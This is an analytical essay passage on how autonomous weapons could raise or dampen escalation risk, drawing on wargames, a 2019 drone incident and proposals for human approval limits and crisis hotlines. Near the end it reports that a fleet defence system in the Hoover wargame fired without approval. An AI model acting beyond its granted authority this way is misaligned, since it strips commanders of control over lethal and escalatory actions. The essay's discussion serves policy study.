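Losing a machine gives a leader less reason to retaliate than losing a crew. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to strike Iran but called off the attack, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. This is only one case, and Trump may have had other reasons, but he could hardly have given the same explanation if Iran had killed an American pilot.

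RAND's analysis of its game supports the same conclusion. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considered escalation least likely when people make the decisions and most of the forces in the field are machines. It considered escalation most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the field, because the software's decisions then put human lives at risk.

But low stakes can also encourage attacks. In the RAND game, China may have considered it safe to attack uncrewed ships and aircraft, yet those attacks led to the sinking of the submarine. A state that wouldn't risk killing a crew might still shoot down drones, and its opponent might lose patience after repeated losses.

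In Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, Oliver Guest gives two further reasons for doubt. Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for places where communications are poor, so news of a clash would reach any system connected to nuclear decisions with a delay. Nuclear powers have also fought each other without using nuclear weapons. Guest guesses that AI will raise the likelihood of nuclear war over 30 years by about 30 percent, and he attributes only 5 percent of that increase to autonomous weapons. If the risk were otherwise 10 percent, AI would raise it to 13 percent, and autonomous weapons would account for

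3 × 0.05 = 0.15

of those three percentage points. He describes these figures as subjective, and he based them mostly on reading from early 2022.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, read the historical record less optimistically. They argue that smaller wars constantly risked drawing the superpowers into fighting each other, and that leaders prevented this, sometimes only narrowly. Leaders had hours to decide, could talk to each other and could hold back or disown the local forces they supported. Faster, more autonomous weapons would weaken these protections. If this argument is right, past restraint is a poor guide to a war in which leaders have only minutes to decide.

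Autonomous weapons could also cause escalation by working well, and controls against malfunction wouldn't remove that risk. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist, told Keating that if AI helped the United States win a war over Taiwan quickly, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons right away.

### What limits would cost a commander

An armed force could require a senior commander's approval before its software proposed an attack on submarine bases, warning radars or satellites that carry nuclear orders. The captain of the Southern frigate might then remain under missile attack while waiting for permission to destroy the radar guiding the missiles. The North could also put ordinary air defences next to protected sites. The list of protected targets would be incomplete, because states keep many of their nuclear arrangements secret. A government could protect its own nuclear communications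 by moving ordinary military traffic to other satellites. This would be expensive and would show an enemy exactly which satellites to attack in a nuclear war, but attacks on the ordinary satellites would no longer damage nuclear communications.

Limits on returning fire address the danger of machines reacting to each other. A ship's gun could destroy an incoming missile automatically, while a person decided whether to attack the ship that fired it. A drone force could send no more than one replacement for each drone lost, or withdraw after a set number of exchanges until a commander renewed its orders. Withdrawing would resemble the pause that helped to stop the stock market crash, except that only one side would pause. If the North discovered the limit, it could send a larger wave or attack during the pause. In the RAND game, Japan and the United States relied more on human decisions and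 left the initiative to China.

Similar limits in cyber defence would let software block an attack but require a person's approval before the software entered a foreign network. The attackers' computers might then keep running for hours while officials worked out who owned them.

Limits also work only if machines stay within them. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, told Keating that meaningful human control means, at a minimum, that a system will not exceed the authority it has been given. The fleet defence system in the Hoover game did not meet that minimum, because it fired without approval.

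If the limits fail, leaders need a way to tell each other that an attack was a mistake. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States and China are planning a channel for AI incidents. A call couldn't stop a four-minute exchange between drones, but it might stop a president from responding with a deliberate attack. To be believed, the South might have to admit that its drones had malfunctioned, explain rules that the North could later exploit, and order its own forces to hold fire while it waited for a reply.
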